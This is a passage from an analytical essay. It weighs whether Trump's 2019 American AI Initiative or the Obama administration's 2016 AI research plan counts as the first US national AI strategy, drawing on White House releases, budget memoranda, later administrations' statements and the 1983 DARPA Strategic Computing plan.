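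OSTP was less careful when it announced the same report on 20 November. According to a copy of the release in UC Davis' *Federal Progress Report on Advancing AI R&D* (2019), OSTP said the report documented advances made to deliver on "the Trump Administration's AI R&D national strategy". But the report covers a period that began in 2016, when Obama was president. Biegel and Kurose used a very similar phrase that year, calling their plan a national strategy for AI research and development. If OSTP meant that kind of strategy, the Obama administration produced the first one. OSTP's wording also makes it harder to defend the later claim by arguing that a research plan is not a national strategy.

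The fullest account from Trump's first term is the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), an annual report published that February. Its opening letter, from Michael Kratsios and Lynne Parker, refers to the Initiative as "this national strategy" and then lists the administration's firsts:

- the first president to name AI as a research priority, in 2017
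- the first international statement on AI principles
- the first strategy for engagement in AI technical standards
- the first reporting of government-wide, non-defence spending on AI research
- the first AI regulatory document

The list does not include the national strategy itself. In the accompanying press release, as far as the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *White House Releases American AI Initiative* (2020) reproduces it, OSTP called the initiative "the U.S. national strategy" but used "first-ever" only for other things. Kratsios and Parker knew the 2016 research plan well, since he had signed the letter opening the 2019 update and she had co-chaired the task force behind the original. That may be why they did not call the strategy the first, as the White House did eleven months later, but they did not explain their wording.

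In a box on the 2019 update, the annual report identifies the 2016 research plan as the source of the "original seven strategies". The box gives the plan's year but does not name Obama. The executive summary alone would give readers a different impression, because OSTP wrote there that the administration had "updated its AI R&D strategic plan".

OSTP was also unclear about whether the Initiative was the strategy or a way of carrying one out. In the introduction, it traced the development of a national strategy to discussions after the May 2018 summit and said Trump signed the order "to further this strategy". Elsewhere it treated the Initiative and the strategy as the same thing. The strategy had also grown from five areas of emphasis in the February 2019 summary to six main elements in the annual report. The addition was the government's own use of AI, which the order had barely touched.

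Some claims to be first depend on narrow wording. For example, OSTP reported $973.5 million of unclassified, non-defence AI research for fiscal year 2020, and said agencies had broken down such spending "for the first time in history". NITRD had already published a government-wide total in 2016, but the breakdown by agency was new and is useful for tracking spending.

### Was Trump the first president to make AI a research priority?

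Most years, the White House budget office and OSTP send agencies a memorandum on which kinds of research to favour in their next budget requests. A president would naturally name a research priority there, so the memoranda are a fairly direct way to check the claim.

- **July 2014.** Deese and Holdren (2014), in *Science and Technology Priorities for the FY 2016 Budget*, listed robotics and big data but neither AI nor machine learning.
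- **July 2015.** Holdren (2015), in *Multi-Agency Science and Technology Priorities for the FY 2017 Budget*, again included robotics and big data, and again left out AI and machine learning.
- **August 2017.** Mulvaney and Kratsios (2017), in *FY 2019 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, named machine learning and autonomous systems in a list of six emerging technologies, alongside gene editing and energy storage. The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear.
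- **July 2018.** The next memorandum has a section on AI, quantum information science and "strategic" computing. AIP, the American Institute of Physics, contrasted this in its policy news service with the "passing references" to machine learning a year earlier.

Kratsios signed the 2017 memorandum, so he was describing his own work when he wrote in 2020 that Trump had made history in 2017. The claim has some basis, because machine learning is the branch of AI behind most of the field's recent progress. But one item in a list of six is weak support for it, and the claim would be much easier to defend if the date were 2018.

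The timing of the memoranda also favours Trump in this comparison. Holdren's 2015 memorandum covered the Obama administration's last budget cycle, as the pharmacology society ASPET noted in *OSTP Issues 2017 Priorities Memo*. A library record for the Office of Management and Budget's *Multi-agency science and technology priorities for the FY ... budget* (2015) suggests that this was the last Obama memorandum, since the next title in the series is the Trump administration's. Obama's last budget guidance therefore came 15 months before his administration published its two AI documents. It is good evidence that AI was not a named priority in 2015, but it doesn't show whether that was still true in late 2016.

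By then, the 2016 policy report had recommended that the federal government prioritise basic and long-term AI research, and the government had a plan for such research. The recommendation was advice from a council, whereas agencies are told in budget guidance what to ask for. This difference supports a narrower claim for Trump. Judging by the memoranda from 2014 onwards, his administration was the first to include AI in this kind of budget guidance, but it goes too far to say that no earlier president had treated AI research as a priority.

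Trump's better argument is about money. His budget request for fiscal year 2021 included more than $850 million for AI at the National Science Foundation, over 70 percent more than the year before. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy said the request put non-defence AI research on course to double by 2022. The 2016 documents came with no comparable request. A request that large is stronger evidence that AI was a priority than a phrase in a memorandum, although Congress still had to approve the money.

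### The Biden administration's version

The Biden administration's National Science and Technology Council said in its *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* that the new plan followed others "issued in 2016 and 2019". The update kept the eight existing strategies, reused text from both earlier editions and added a ninth strategy on international collaboration. More than 60 people and organisations had sent comments, many of which supported the approach of the earlier plans.

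This account is fair and gives neither Obama nor Trump special credit. It does not settle the dispute, because the council was describing a series of research plans, not national strategies. Like NITRD in 2016, the council left regulation to other documents, here the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a risk management framework. When it introduced the National AI Initiative Office, the council credited the 2020 Act of Congress, which is accurate but leaves out the executive order that launched the Initiative.

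Biden's staff gave Trump less credit on national security. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024) announced "the first-ever National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence" on 24 October, more than five years after Trump had signed a National Security Presidential Memorandum on the subject. Executive Order 13859, in the Federal Register, cites Trump's memorandum of 11 February 2019, "Protecting the United States Advantage in Artificial Intelligence and Related Critical Technologies".

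Two arguments support the Biden White House's claim that its memorandum was first. One is a technicality that few readers would guess. Trump's directives had the word "Presidential" in their name and Biden's did not, so Biden's was literally the first National Security Memorandum on AI. The other is that Biden's memorandum was broader. Judging by its title, Trump's was about protecting an American lead from rivals. Biden's covered much more, including the supply of advanced chips, intelligence on foreign efforts to steal American technology, the role of the AI Safety Institute, and rules for how security agencies could use AI themselves. The White House could have called it the first comprehensive memorandum with little risk of contradiction.

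The next day, an outside news report, *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security* (McKenzie, 2024), repeated "first-ever" as fact. Such claims are easy to copy and tedious to check, especially when the earlier document is a security directive that most people have never heard of. The episode also shows that more than one party has exaggerated its firsts in AI policy.

### Trump's second term

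When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the White House made a narrower claim. *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) says that he "signed the first-ever Executive Order on AI in 2019", and *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies*, published that July, repeats the sentence. Both fact sheets keep several claims to firsts from his first term, such as the first national AI research institutes and the world's first AI regulatory guidance, but neither repeats the claim to the first national AI strategy.

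The claim that Trump's order was the first executive order on AI appears to hold. The two documents of October 2016 were reports, not orders. The nearest earlier order is probably Executive Order 13702 of July 2015, in which Obama created a National Strategic Computing Initiative, but it was about supercomputers. An earlier order may mention AI in passing, though none is known to have AI as its subject. Still, being the first executive order on AI is a modest achievement, and it does not make the initiative the first national AI strategy.

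Kratsios, by then director of OSTP, still made the broader claim when he discussed the new AI Action Plan about a week after its release in July 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, transcribed the event as *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*. He credited Trump with the first executive order on AI in American history and added that "he set the first national strategy". He also recalled that AI was not on the cover of every newspaper at the time and that most Washington think tanks had nobody writing about it. OSTP's public workshops had drawn large audiences in 2016, though his memory of the general mood may be fair.

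Kratsios was more cautious in September. In *AI've Got a Plan*, his written statement to a Senate subcommittee, Kratsios (2025) called the Action Plan a giant leap that furthered "the first steps President Trump took for American AI dominance in 2018". This could mean only that they were Trump's own first steps, which nobody would dispute. The date does not match the Initiative, which Trump launched in February 2019. Kratsios may have been thinking of the May 2018 summit and the Select Committee set up at that time, or he may have made a mistake.

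Kratsios (2026) used almost the same sentence in testimony to a House committee in January 2026, but placed the first steps in Trump's "first term" without giving a year. A week earlier, at a trade show in Las Vegas, he had traced the administration's AI strategy to a 2019 executive order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Science Office Outlines Strategy to Win AI Race* (2026). He did not claim in either statement that nobody had a strategy before.

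By the summer of 2026, the White House was emphasizing Trump's second term. Its June fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls him "the most forward leaning President on innovation in American history" and cites achievements beginning with his return to office. This claim is broader than the one about the first national AI strategy and harder to test.

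### How outsiders date the strategy

Catalogues of national strategies mostly agree with the White House on the date. Kung's 2020 survey for CIFAR gives February 2019, and the 2021 edition of Stanford's annual AI Index also lists the American AI Initiative as a 2019 strategy. AIhub's *USA releases American AI initiative annual report* (2020) says the Initiative was launched in February 2019 "with the aim of creating an AI strategy", which would make the order the start of work on a strategy rather than a finished one.

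These entries are weaker evidence than they look. Someone compiling a catalogue wants to identify each country's current strategy and will usually pick the most recent or most official candidate. So an entry for 2019 doesn't necessarily mean that the compiler read the 2016 documents and rejected them.

In a June 2018 overview of national strategies, published before his survey for CIFAR, Dutton wrote that the Obama White House's reports had laid the foundation for an American strategy, but that the United States had no coordinated national strategy. He named Canada, whose programme dates from 2017, as the first country to release one. That ranking holds only if the American documents of 2016 do not count as a national strategy. Many people repeat the claim about Canada, usually without noticing that it depends on excluding those documents.

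Corinne Cath and colleagues at Oxford reached a similar view in an article first published in 2017, before the White House's publicity for Trump's initiative could have influenced them. They compared the 2016 policy report with reports issued the same month by the European Parliament and a committee of the British House of Commons. They thought that all three dealt adequately with a range of ethical, social and economic questions, but that none offered an overarching political vision or a long-term strategy. However, they were looking for a strategy to build a good society with AI, which is a more demanding standard than Dutton's.

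The view that the 2016 research plan was a national strategy has less support among cataloguers, but it is not a fringe view. Cornillie took it in the week of Trump's order, and even the 2019 update described other countries' plans as versions of the 2016 plan. If those foreign plans were national strategies, the 2016 plan probably was too, unless the update was referring only to research.

Some of the best evidence for the White House's claim comes from Jim Mattis, Trump's first defense secretary. In May 2018 he sent Trump a memo urging him to create a national strategy for AI and warning that the United States was not keeping pace with China and other countries. The New York Times reported on the memo in August of that year. Mattis ran the department with the largest stake in AI, and he evidently did not think the country had a usable strategy. He may have meant only that the Trump administration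 lacked one, because a previous administration's plan is of little use to a cabinet secretary if the new president ignores it.

Calls for a strategy continued after the order. In December 2020, nearly two years later, the House of Representatives adopted a non-binding resolution on the principles that should guide a national AI strategy. Its sponsors were Will Hurd, a Republican, and Robin Kelly, a Democrat, so it was not simply a partisan attack on the president. Mattis's request and the resolution are both better read as complaints about quality, because politicians often call for a strategy when they mean a better one or one with more money. But if the request is evidence that the 2016 documents were not a national strategy, the resolution is also some evidence that the 2019 order was not a complete one.

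### Would a loose definition go back to 1983?

The US government had a plan for AI research long before either administration released its own. In October 1983, DARPA published a strategic plan for what became the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly in response to a Japanese programme to build a new generation of computers. The initiative funded research on machine vision, speech recognition, expert systems and faster hardware. It also had three military goals: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years and spent roughly $1 billion over a decade.

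The 1983 plan is stronger on funding and milestones than the 2016 documents or the 2019 order. DARPA had a budget and a schedule of technical targets, such as how fast the vehicle should be able to follow a road by a given year. If the 2016 research plan counts as a national AI strategy merely because it was a federal "strategic plan" for AI research, it is hard to exclude the 1983 plan, which predates Obama's by more than thirty years.

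The 1983 plan can be excluded on the grounds that it was not national, since it belonged to one agency in one department and served military needs, whereas the 2016 research plan set priorities for both civilian and defence research. Dutton's rule against single initiatives would exclude DARPA's programme for the same reason. But this argument makes coordination across the government the deciding feature, and the American AI Initiative, which a president signed, has that too. A supporter of the 2016 documents who uses this argument to exclude the 1983 plan therefore needs to show that those documents coordinated federal policy on AI, and cannot rely on the research plan's title.
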